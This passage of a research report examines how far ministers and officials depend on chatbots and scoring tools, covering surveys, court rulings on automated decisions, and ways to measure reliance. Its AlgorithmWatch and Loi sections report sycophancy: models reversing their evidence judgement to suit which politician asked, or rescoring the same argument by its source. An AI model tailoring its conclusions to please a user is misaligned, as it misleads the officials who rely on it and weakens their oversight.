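The seven questions may also be a small part of his ChatGPT use. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) covers only what he asked as secretary of state. The department had already refused to release his full history in *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). In *ChatGPT history of ministers using government emails* (2025), it told another requester that it held no transcripts of ministers' conversations with ChatGPT through government email accounts. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts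 as "vexatious", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*.

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, has described much heavier use. He told the newspaper Die Zeit in December 2025 that he often spent one or two hours a day using chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He would give the chatbot loose ideas and ask it to organise them and add two or three more. He would then think about the result and try again, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his official prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

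Both statements could be true if Wildberger used the chatbots privately, which is how opposition members of parliament later described the interview. But whether the use was private or official matters little for its influence, because a minister who spends an hour in the evening organising his thoughts with a chatbot will probably take those thoughts to work the next morning.

In June 2026 Die Zeit reported that at least one of Wildberger's speeches was entirely AI-generated, and that others, including four to parliament, probably contained AI-written passages. His spokesman confirmed that he "uses AI as a support tool", according to dpa's *German digital minister faces scrutiny for use of AI in official texts*. In the Bundestag's *Nutzung von generativer Künstlicher Intelligenz durch die Bundesregierung* (2026), the government responded to written questions about the speeches by saying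 that people check AI-generated text and remain responsible for it. It said it had no further information about prompts or the extent of AI use, which it described as intermediate steps in internal work. It also collects no data on how much time the ministry's leaders spend with chatbots, so its files would be little help in measuring their dependence.

A generated speech is weak evidence that a chatbot influenced policy. If the cabinet has already agreed on a law, the chatbot may supply only the words a minister uses to defend it. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, seems to have had this kind of help. He said he tried an AI tool on a pension law his government had already decided to introduce, and was astonished by what it offered, "even down to specific wording". But wording can also create policy. Suppose a minister asks for a stronger ending and the new draft includes a promise to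 halve waiting times. If the minister reads it out, officials will have to find a way to keep the promise.

In November 2026 a train passenger photographed an aide to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, using ChatGPT on one of his speeches. The aide was asking how to make it "a little more emotive" (Lloyd, 2026, *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*). Downing Street said that Burnham writes most of his own speeches and that the aide had wanted feedback on a finished draft. None of ChatGPT's suggestions reached the final speech, according to the Press Association, cited in New Vision's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026).

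If that is right, the speech did not depend on ChatGPT. A simple check would be to compare the draft, ChatGPT's reply and the speech Burnham gave.

Some governments restrict particular uses of AI. *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that Irish departments told the Irish Examiner that civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from members of parliament or the media. A civil servant could follow that rule and still use a chatbot to help form a view of the subject before writing an answer.

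### The Penta survey

Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. It found that 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% the year before. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that this makes AI as common a source as experts and web searches.

The most common uses were researching the background to a policy or issue (42%), drafting or editing documents such as memos (40%), and brainstorming (34%). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% compared with 57%) and to find it helpful in shaping their views (30% compared with 23%). Democrats were more likely to avoid it entirely (13% compared with 5%).

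Ministers and policy staff seem to use AI more than most government employees do. In a Gallup survey from late 2025, 21% of American public-sector employees said they used AI daily or several times a week (Makridis, *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*). The two surveys asked different questions at different times, but the gap is wide.

The 27% figure counts respondents who say that AI informs their perspective, so it measures awareness rather than influence. Since about 60% use AI every day, at least a third of respondents use it daily without saying that it informs their perspective. Some of them may only be correcting grammar. Others may have absorbed a chatbot's choice of facts without noticing, as readers of a summary with a changed tone might. The figure can also overstate influence, because someone who says that AI informs their view might have reached the same view by reading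 a newspaper.

The survey also can't measure indirect influence. If a junior official uses a chatbot to write a memo that persuades a senior official who never uses AI, the senior official would truthfully answer that AI does not inform their views. Since 40% of respondents use AI to write and edit, many officials may be influenced this way.

The rise from 17% to 27% is still informative. If Penta asked similar people the same question in both years, a change that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But some of it may come from people becoming more willing to admit to using AI.

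### The tariff formula

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world, including high ones on some poor countries that buy few American goods. Observers worked out a formula that produced the tariff rates, then found that several chatbots gave much the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits, along with warnings that it was crude and risky. AlgorithmWatch presents the episode as an extreme example of chatbots influencing a government, but concedes that the influence is "unprovable".

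The administration gave its own account of the method. The Office of the United States Trade Representative, which handles trade policy, described each rate as the tariff needed to bring trade with that country into balance. Its formula was

*tariff = trade deficit ÷ (4 × 0.25 × imports)*

The office cited economic research to support its method and did not mention AI. In the formula, the 4 represents how strongly imports fall when their price rises, and the 0.25 is the share of a tariff that shows up in import prices. Since 4 times 0.25 is 1, they cancel out, leaving the deficit divided by imports. If the United States bought $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $40 billion, the deficit would be $60 billion and the formula would give 60%. The administration then set the tariff at about half that rate, with a minimum of 10%.

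The figures may cancel because officials started from the economics and chose values that happened to multiply to 1, or because they started from the simple ratio, wherever they got it, and added the economics afterwards.

The similarity is weaker evidence of copying if officials were likely to arrive at this formula without a chatbot. Suppose an outsider initially thought there was a 10% chance that officials had copied a chatbot's answer, and a 90% chance that copying would produce this formula. Dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest calculation available, so officials working alone might have chosen it 45% of the time. In that case, the match raises the chance that they copied from 10% to only about 18%. If officials working alone would have chosen it only 5% of the time, the match raises that chance to about 67%.

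Nobody outside the administration knows which figure is closer. Chatbots learn from text that officials can also read, so officials and chatbots could easily have used the same source. People also tried the chatbots after the announcement, so some that could search the web might have found news stories about the formula.

Dated prompts and drafts would be far better evidence. In the humanities case, such records showed that the wish to cancel grants probably came before ChatGPT's labels. Without similar records for the tariffs, outsiders can see only that the decision matches a chatbot's output, which is no better evidence of dependence here than it was in the Polish job centres.

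### How an answer can shape a view

Like the asylum summaries, a chatbot's answer can influence a decision through what it leaves out. A minister who gets a list of 10 reasons why businesses are slow to adopt AI will probably discuss those 10, even if the most important reason is missing from the list.

The framing of a question also affects the answer, and it often comes from the official. Kyle's question assumed that adoption was slow, so it invited a list of explanations rather than a check of whether British businesses were behind. Chatbots may add assumptions too, and AlgorithmWatch warns that they tend to present institutions' assumptions as neutral facts. Some research suggests that even asking for a more concise answer makes it less accurate.

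Another risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to adjust its answers to what the user seems to want. An official who writes "we are worried that regulation will hurt small firms" may get more evidence supporting that concern than one who asks a neutral question. Models may also give too much weight to authorities the user cites. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gave models the same wrong answer, attributed either to a verified expert source or to a user who claimed expertise, and treated the two kinds of deference as "not interchangeable". A model that resists a minister's opinion might therefore still accept a mistake in a report the minister quotes.

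When many officials ask chatbots similar questions, the answers they get may converge. Suppose five advisers each have a 30% chance of missing a serious objection to a plan. If they work independently, all five will miss it in about one plan in 400. If they all rely on the same chatbot answer, and it omits the objection 30% of the time, they may all miss it in 30 plans out of 100. The minister then loses the protection of asking several people, even though each adviser is no more likely to make a mistake than before.

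The minister may also mistake the memos' agreement for strong support, when five memos from different departments recommending the same option may be five versions of one answer. Checking each memo separately would not reveal this, because each could be accurate and well argued. The example shows how much damage convergence could do, but how often it happens in government is unknown.

### The same question from two politicians

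AlgorithmWatch tested whether details that officials might add to a prompt change a chatbot's answer. Some official guides advise staff to add such details, such as which minister will read the briefing. The researchers had to write the prompts themselves because governments release few real ones.

In one test, the user was a policy analyst preparing for a hearing in the German parliament. The model had to draft a reply to each of two politicians' offices that had emailed for help. Each reply had to state whether the evidence better supported strong regulation of AI (A) or caution about regulation (B).

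| | First email | Second email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD | Office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU |
| Worry expressed | Without strong rules, dominant firms will become entrenched | Sweeping rules will burden firms and favour those with big legal teams |
| Request | An evidence-based answer that acknowledges uncertainty | The same |
| Position the reply called better supported | A, with medium confidence | B, with medium confidence |

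At most one of the two positions on AI regulation can be better supported by the evidence. A politician who saw only one reply would have no way of knowing that the other existed. Asking for an evidence-based answer did not prevent the reversal.

AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But the emails also expressed opposite worries, so the model may have responded to the stated opinion rather than the name. The researchers could have tested this by swapping the names on Merz's and Esken's emails. The instruction to be "maximally helpful to this recipient" may also have encouraged the model to take sides. These objections matter less for real offices, where the model would usually receive a politician's name and opinion together.

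In another test, the model rated an argument for nuclear power in Switzerland from 0 (invalid) to 1 (compelling and well-evidenced). The rating was 0.78 when the prompt attributed the argument to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, a university research institute, and 0.58 when it attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that the foundation's record made the pro-nuclear stance "highly implausible".

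AlgorithmWatch calls this effect coherence bias, and worries that officials would not think to look for it. Many people would expect the opposite effect, because an argument that persuades its usual opponents may be unusually strong.

The doubt about who wrote the argument was reasonable, though. The researchers had invented the attribution, and a campaign group that suddenly praises its opponents' position may well have been misquoted. An official would benefit from a warning about that, but the model lowered its score for the quality of the argument, and an official who sorted 50 submissions by score would never see the reason.

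### How far the tests can be trusted

The tests were small. Similar changes to other prompts had no such effect, and sometimes the model's reply noted that the prompt asked for support for a particular view. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports 26 runs of the source tests with two models that are now old, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The ratings did not change at all in eight of those runs. In most runs the model rated the same text several times in one conversation under different names, so the contrast between the names may have affected the ratings.

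The effect also varied in direction. In one run, an argument for loosening Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing scored 0.65 without a source and 0.75 when attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for wanting strict limits. Here the surprising source counted in the argument's favor.

Loi then ran a larger study, registering the predictions in advance and requesting each rating separately. The study collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and a separate evaluation system. The clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, which rated two arguments about American AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and the College Republicans, a conservative student organisation.

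| Average rating by GPT-6 Sol | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Only the national-security argument scored lower under CODEPINK's name, so the effect depended on the combination of source and argument, not on the source alone. Loi attributes this to the model penalising a poor fit between the two, but the study can't rule out other explanations, such as differences in how credible or expert each group seems. It also didn't collect ratings of the arguments without a named source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or the College Republicans' name raised it.

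This is stronger evidence of the effect than the earlier tests provided, and it comes from a newer model. But it doesn't show that officials depend on the model's output, since they might ignore the rating or never ask for one. To find out whether the effect reaches policy, researchers would have to randomly assign each official one of the two versions and compare what they recommend.

### The Chancellor Trap

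In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that rulers can lose power without anyone taking it from them. Niu distinguishes the right to decide from the capacity to process the information that decisions require. Chinese emperors had the right to decide but could not read every report from their huge territory, so they relied on people who selected, carried and drafted documents for them. Those people could determine many outcomes while the emperor kept his title and seal.

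Niu takes three warnings from Chinese history. In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had contradicted him. After that, few people would tell the emperor anything the chancellor disliked. In the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs began as messengers and gained the power to decide which reports reached the emperor first. The third warning, from the Ming dynasty, is about the power of people who prepare drafts.

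Niu sees a counterpart to each of these in AI systems. Training that rewards pleasing answers can make a model less likely to state unwelcome truths, search and ranking determine which documents an official sees, and a polished draft becomes the default decision.

The argument rests on how long checking takes. Suppose a minister gets 20 papers a day and can approve each in five minutes, while checking one against its sources takes two hours. In an eight-hour day she has time to check three. Approving the other 17 on trust is a sensible use of her time, even if she suspects that one of them is wrong. Niu concludes that such dependence is "rational and durable", so it will persist even if officials learn more about AI.

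The comparison is limited because Zhao Gao could have people killed, whereas an official who ignores a chatbot loses at most some time. He also had ambitions of his own, but a chatbot doesn't need any to have influence, because anyone or anything that prepares the papers has some, whether by design or by accident.

Niu also compares countries between 2016 and 2024, and finds that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suggests that these governments may deal with failures internally, before the public hears of them. Another possible explanation is that they have fewer failures. The comparison provides little evidence about ministers, since it counts public incidents rather than decisions that depended on a draft.

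Niu's argument is more useful as a guide to what a government should record. If power has moved to whatever prepares the papers, there should be signs that a department could look for in its files, such as fewer options reaching the minister, sources that nobody can trace, and objections that have no effect.

### Changing the supplier

Governments change their AI tools often, usually for reasons unrelated to policy. In summer 2025 the British government's own assistant, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users who sent about 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. The Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini, while the Ministry of Justice had agreed to give ChatGPT to 2,500 civil servants.

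Carvao, Adler and colleagues point out that when an agency changes its AI supplier, it may also change what the system flags, plays down or misses. An official who asked about the risks of a housing plan in June, before such a change, and again in November, after it, could get different lists even if the plan and the evidence had not changed. The people who chose the new supplier would probably have compared prices and security, and might not have thought they were influencing housing policy.

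Loi provides some evidence that models differ in this way. GPT-6 Sol and two Claude models showed source effects above the study's threshold in both the German and Swiss tests, while GPT-4o stayed below it in every comparison. If a department moved from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Sol, the name on a submission might therefore matter more. GPT-6 Sol is a much more capable model, so this would not make it a worse adviser overall.

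A change of chatbot supplier also makes it possible to measure officials' dependence, as ICE's edits to its detention software did. A department could put the same set of past questions to the old and new models, then check whether officials' recommendations changed after the switch mainly on the subjects where the models' answers differed.

### Advisers have always filtered

One reply to these worries is that ministers have always depended on people who choose what they see. Private secretaries summarise, advisers favour certain policies, and civil servants learn which arguments a minister likes. Niu accepts this, and argues that what matters is whether the ruler can still question and check what arrives. AlgorithmWatch also accepts that bias and hidden influence in government existed before chatbots.

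As the reply shows, the tests lacked a human comparison. A policy analyst asked to help both Esken's office and Merz's might also have written two flattering replies. People may even be worse than models at ignoring who made an argument. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people to judge the reasoning in 32 comments on news headlines under different source labels, and reports that the labels biased people more than they biased language models. The participants were online recruits, not policy advisers, but the finding is a reason not to assume that human advice is neutral.

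Chatbots still differ from human advisers. A minister usually knows an adviser's politics and can allow for them. She can also ask the adviser why he left out a fact, whereas a chatbot's explanation of its own omission may not be the real reason. And a biased adviser influences one minister, while thousands of officials in several governments may use the same model.

But chatbots may also widen the range of options officials consider. A junior official with an hour to write a briefing might think of two options, and a chatbot can add several more in seconds, along with the best case against each. Wildberger routinely asks chatbots for extra ideas. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Singapore's government has built a tool for this called Ideathon, which uses several models and lets officials adjust how creative its suggestions are.

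Chatbots could give each official more options to consider but leave the government as a whole with fewer. For example, five officials might each think of three options for reducing hospital waiting times. Some of these overlap, so the minister hears ten. With a chatbot, each official might consider six options, but all five officials consider the same six. Each briefing is better, but the minister has four fewer options to choose from. In a trial that marked each briefing separately for quality and speed, this would look like a success.

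## European data protection law: when advice counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people special protection when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a computer-generated score can itself be the decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 may therefore apply even when an official signs the final decision. This makes the official's dependence on the score a legal question, but the court did not explain how to measure it.

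### Article 22 and the human signature

Article 22 bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Even then, the person must be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human step in. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

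The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap. Suppose a benefits office's software proposes rejecting 1,000 claims, and a clerk clicks "confirm" on each one without opening the file. If any human step exempts a decision from Article 22, those clicks are enough to avoid the ban. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines adopted in 2018, which said that token human involvement would not count. But an Austrian court held in 2020 that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention.

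### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete some that she said was wrong. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA gave her score as 85.96% and described its method in general terms. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

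OQ complained to the data protection regulator in the state of Hesse, lost, and appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was already a decision under Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), the judges ruled that it was if the lender draws strongly on the score.

The judges reached this answer by checking three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a term they held to be broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, which was easy to establish because a computer produced the score. Third, it must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score leads banks to refuse a loan application "in almost all cases", and the judges accepted this as enough.

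Treating the score as the decision makes the bank employee's signature irrelevant, because the employee acts only after the decision that Article 22 covers.

The judges also saw a practical problem with treating only the bank as the decision-maker, because OQ could not then demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA. She could ask the bank, but banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The CJEU called this a "lacuna in legal protection".

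### A legal test without a measurement

"In almost all cases" describes how often banks refused people with poor scores, which is an agreement rate. This rate could be just as high at a bank that would have refused nearly all of those people anyway because of their low incomes as at one that would have lent to most of them without the score. A test based on near-automatic agreement can also miss real influence, as with the bail recommendations that influenced Kentucky's judges even though the judges usually rejected them.

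The simpler test has some merit. A person whose poor score almost certainly leads to refusal has good reason to want the score explained, even if the bank might have refused them anyway. Outsiders can also observe refusals more easily than they can find out what a bank would have done without the score. But the judges set no threshold, so it is unclear whether 90% agreement between scores and decisions would be enough, or 75%.

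Verfassungsblog also points out that the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how each customer will use the score. A government tool used in many offices raises the same problem. If staff in one job centre follow a score almost every time and staff in the next treat it as one fact among several, the score might count as a decision only in the first.

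The judgment attracted attention beyond credit scoring on the day it came out. Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems to credit agencies because both often do preparatory work for someone else's decision, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

### Austria's job-seeker scores

Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment to a government tool. The country's Public Employment Service, the AMS, had started work in 2016 on AMAS, a program to help its counsellors estimate people's chances of finding a job. AMAS used ten kinds of data, including age, gender, education, health problems and caring responsibilities, to calculate how likely a person was to be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. It then sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances.

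A person's group affected what help they could get, as in Poland. The AMS meant to concentrate support on the middle group. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the low group could still use 90–95% of the support on offer, but not expensive specialist training. AMAS did not take into account motivation, addiction, debt or housing. Counsellors were supposed to discuss the result with the person and then make the final decision themselves.

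The AMS planned to make AMAS compulsory for counsellors from January 2021. The data protection authority banned it before then, and the case went through the courts for five years.

| Date | Who decided | Result | View of the counsellors' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Data protection authority | Banned AMAS | Counsellors might base some decisions on the score alone |
| December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Lifted the ban | Counsellors had the final say, so Article 22 did not apply |
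| December 2023 | Supreme Administrative Court | Set aside the 2020 ruling | Having the final say was not enough |
| September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Lifted the ban again | Counsellors played a real part in the decision |

In 2020 the data protection authority argued that counsellors with shorter interviews might routinely adopt the score. The Federal Administrative Court declined to look into this. It reasoned that the AMS's rules left the decision to counsellors, and that whether the AMS did enough to prevent misuse of the program was a separate matter.

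The Supreme Administrative Court disagreed in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). It accepted that existing law let the AMS use personal data to assess people's job prospects, but noted that the bank in the SCHUFA case had also had the final say. The court wrote that guidelines and training might show that counsellors did not rely on the score alone, but that the score could still be decisive. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established how counsellors were to use the score, what else they considered, or how much weight the other factors carried.

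This ruling extended the SCHUFA test to a case involving only one organisation. OQ had to deal with two companies, neither of which could or would explain the score. An Austrian job-seeker dealt only with the AMS, which both ran the program and employed the counsellors, so there was little risk of being sent back and forth. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the test anyway, since the separation between calculating a score and acting on it might be purely formal. That reasoning could cover many government tools, because agencies often run the software that advises their own staff.

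If the score was decisive, the AMS would need a law that authorises automated decisions and provides safeguards, and the judges saw no such provision in the statute that governs the AMS.

### The evidence about counsellors

The Federal Administrative Court ruled again on 1 September 2025. PPC Land reports that it relied on several facts about how the AMS had organised the work:

- Counsellors always interviewed the person before assessing their prospects.
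- They had training in judging prospects independently, including factors that the program ignored.
- They could correct a result, and the program could not overwrite the correction.
- They could see an explanation of each result and ask a specialist in their office to check it.
- Offices tracked counsellors' corrections, so that managers could step in if somebody routinely accepted the results.

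The court found "no indications" that counsellors would treat the score as decisive despite all this.

Most of these facts concern what the AMS told and enabled counsellors to do. They are better evidence than a statement that a human decides, and interviews gave counsellors information that the program lacked. But Polish clerks, who also interviewed people and could correct the result, rarely corrected it.

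The tracking of corrections was potentially the most useful item, because it could have shown what counsellors did in practice. AMAS had been in pilot use since the end of 2018, so some records should have existed, but PPC Land's account of the ruling includes no figures from them.

Those records may no longer have existed. The data protection authority's ban also covered storing the data, and the AMS deleted everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, its head Johannes Kopf said in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. If that included the corrections, a ban meant to protect job-seekers led to the loss of the best evidence of whether they needed protection. The court could have used large differences in override rates between offices to decide where to look, though an override rate would not have settled the matter.

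The authority's evidence was also indirect. It cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, which gave reason to check what counsellors did but did not prove that they deferred. With no direct evidence on either side, the outcome depended largely on the burden of proof. The court counted the lack of signs of dependence in the AMS's favour. A court that required the AMS to show that its counsellors decided independently might have ruled the other way on the same facts.

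The authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The AMS won too late for the ruling to be of practical use. Kopf said the service would not revive AMAS and put the value of the lost work at about €2.5 million. He added that today one would probably use AI instead of the system's regression calculations.

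### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles apply to decisions from 5 February 2026, as Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer, explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The regulator, the ICO, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Organisations may now make most kinds of automated decision if they tell people about them and let people respond, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

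Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not say how much involvement is meaningful, but the matching rules for the police and other law-enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), require whoever applies the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

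In March 2026, the ICO published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. The draft proposes a broad meaning for "decision", according to Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*, so a score might count as one in Britain too. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that employers need a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it.

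The British test focuses on the official's work and the SCHUFA test on how strongly the outcome follows the score, so they can give different answers. A caseworker who spends half an hour on each file and agrees with the software 98 times in 100 is surely involved in a meaningful way, but someone who looked only at outcomes might think the software was deciding. Another caseworker might reject every third recommendation without opening the file, just to look independent. The override rate would then be 33%, with no meaningful involvement.

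Authority to change a decision is weak evidence that an official was meaningfully involved in it. US immigration officers in New York were free to release people after 2017 and hardly ever did. An agency that relied on its staff's formal powers could conclude that every decision had meaningful human involvement, and that people were therefore not entitled to the safeguards. Privacy International's complaint about the Home Office's IPIC tool depends on this point.

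Organisations already seem to disagree about what the test requires. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to "evidence of inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement".

### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also regulates how tools are designed. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for deciding who gets public benefits, asylum or a job. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

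Article 14 also names automation bias. The provider must supply the system so that overseers can "remain aware" of this bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this rule places the duty mainly on providers, although automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use the system. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give a job-centre clerk more than five minutes for an interview or stop a manager from questioning every override. The deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system, controls those conditions. The Act separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but Article 14's reference to automation bias is addressed to providers.

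Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the law should require awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the risk itself. Awareness is hard to enforce because a regulator would have to establish what an official was thinking. It may also do little to help officials who, like some of the Polish clerks, already doubt a score but lack the time to correct it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards that will accompany the AI Act should refer to current research on the bias, which would at least give providers a more specific requirement than a general warning.

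Dependence also matters under Article 6 of the Act, which exempts a system on the high-risk list from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Tools that only do preparatory work are among those that can qualify, unless they profile people. A company selling a program that summarises asylum interviews might argue that the program only prepares files. Whether that is true depends on what officials miss when they read the summary instead of the transcript, but the company has to assess whether the exemption applies before it puts the program on the market.

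The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, gives agencies more time to prepare by postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which covers most of the government tools concerned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, Article 14 will not require anyone to design systems to guard against over-reliance.

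The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, warned in its 2025 paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems are too optimistic. For example, a law may rely on a competent person to notice bad advice, but the caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment often missed it.

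### Policy choices

These rules mainly protect individuals from decisions about them. Article 22 would cover an automated refusal to train a particular job-seeker. If a minister took a chatbot's advice and closed the training programme to everyone over 55, Article 22 would not cover that decision, although it would affect far more people. A job-seeker who was then refused automatically could challenge the refusal, but Article 22 would not entitle them to learn that a chatbot had suggested the age limit.

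The AI Act's high-risk list likewise mostly covers uses that affect particular people, so it would normally exclude a general-purpose chatbot that helps a minister think about tariffs or hospital waiting times. The Act also requires organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry that takes this responsibility and has staff check a generated speech could therefore publish it without disclosing the chatbot's role, however little the staff changed.

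## How an agency could measure its own dependence

An agency can start with records that its software already keeps. These take little work to collect but, as the example of the two imaginary offices showed, they aren't enough to measure dependence. The other methods take more work, and some of them change how officials handle real cases.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Data needed |
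|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Officials who accept nearly everything or never open the file | What they would have decided without the tool | Each output as shown, the decision, times, files opened, edits |
| Outages and new versions | Sudden changes in decisions when the advice stops or changes | Gradual effects, and the cause if something else changed at the same time | Dates of outages and updates, and both versions' outputs |
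| First judgement before the advice | How often and how far officials move towards the advice | How officials behave when nobody asks them to decide first | First judgement, advice, final decision |
| Seeded errors | The share of wrong outputs that officials catch | Right advice that they reject | A confidential list of the errors, and officials' responses |
| Withholding at random | The average effect of having the advice | Changes that cancel out, and slow loss of skill | Outputs for every case, including those where nobody saw them |

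### Logs

For every case, the log should record the output exactly as the official saw it, the tool's version, the final decision and the time of each step. If officials enter the tool's inputs themselves, as the Polish clerks did, the log should also record any inputs they changed before accepting the result.

These records are most useful when combined. Suppose officials agreed with the tool in 900 of 1,000 cases. In 600 of those 900, they opened the case file and spent at least ten minutes on it. In the other 300, they decided within a minute and never opened the file, so they had little information besides the tool's output. A manager should look at those 300 first. Some of the 600 decisions may also have depended on the tool, because an official can open a file without reading it.

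If the tool writes summaries, the most useful thing to log is probably whether the official opened the source. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends tracking how often people click through to sources, and suggests that relying heavily on a model while checking little may be a sign of over-reliance.

When an algorithm drafts text for officials, an agency can calculate the edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final text. Researchers often use it to study replies to patients that language models draft for doctors, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. In live trials, nearly all of those drafts needed editing before doctors sent them. But the amount of editing is a poor guide to its importance.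 Changing "refuse" to "grant" in a 500-word draft reverses the decision, while rewriting every sentence in plainer language may leave it unchanged. It would also help to record whether the official changed the conclusion, the reasons or only the wording.

Logs also have a legal use. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has said that human reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. An agency that kept no record of its reviewers' work would struggle to show that they were not doing this.

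### Outages and new versions

An outage gives an agency a period without advice that it didn't have to arrange. The outage may be too short to be much use, though, and officials may put off difficult cases until the tool is working again. The cases they decide during the outage would then be easier than usual, so comparing them with ordinary cases would be misleading. The agency can avoid this by including every case that arrived during the outage, whenever officials decided it, but this will understate the tool's influence because officials will have had advice on the postponed cases.

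When a tool gives wrong output, the agency also needs to know what the right output would have been. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the fault in Allegheny County because the correct scores could be recalculated afterwards, which would have been impossible if the county had kept only the displayed scores. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the others. Where the score had been too low, more than half of the investigations led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the other investigations.

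An agency can also measure its dependence when a tool is updated, as the ICE example showed. It should run both versions on the same cases for a month before the switch and keep the outputs, because the supplier may withdraw the old model afterward. If a recommendation changes at a fixed score, the agency can also compare cases just above and below that score, as Albright did in Kentucky.

### A first judgement before the advice

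An agency can ask officials to record a provisional decision, then show them the advice and record their final decision. When the decision is a number, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)*

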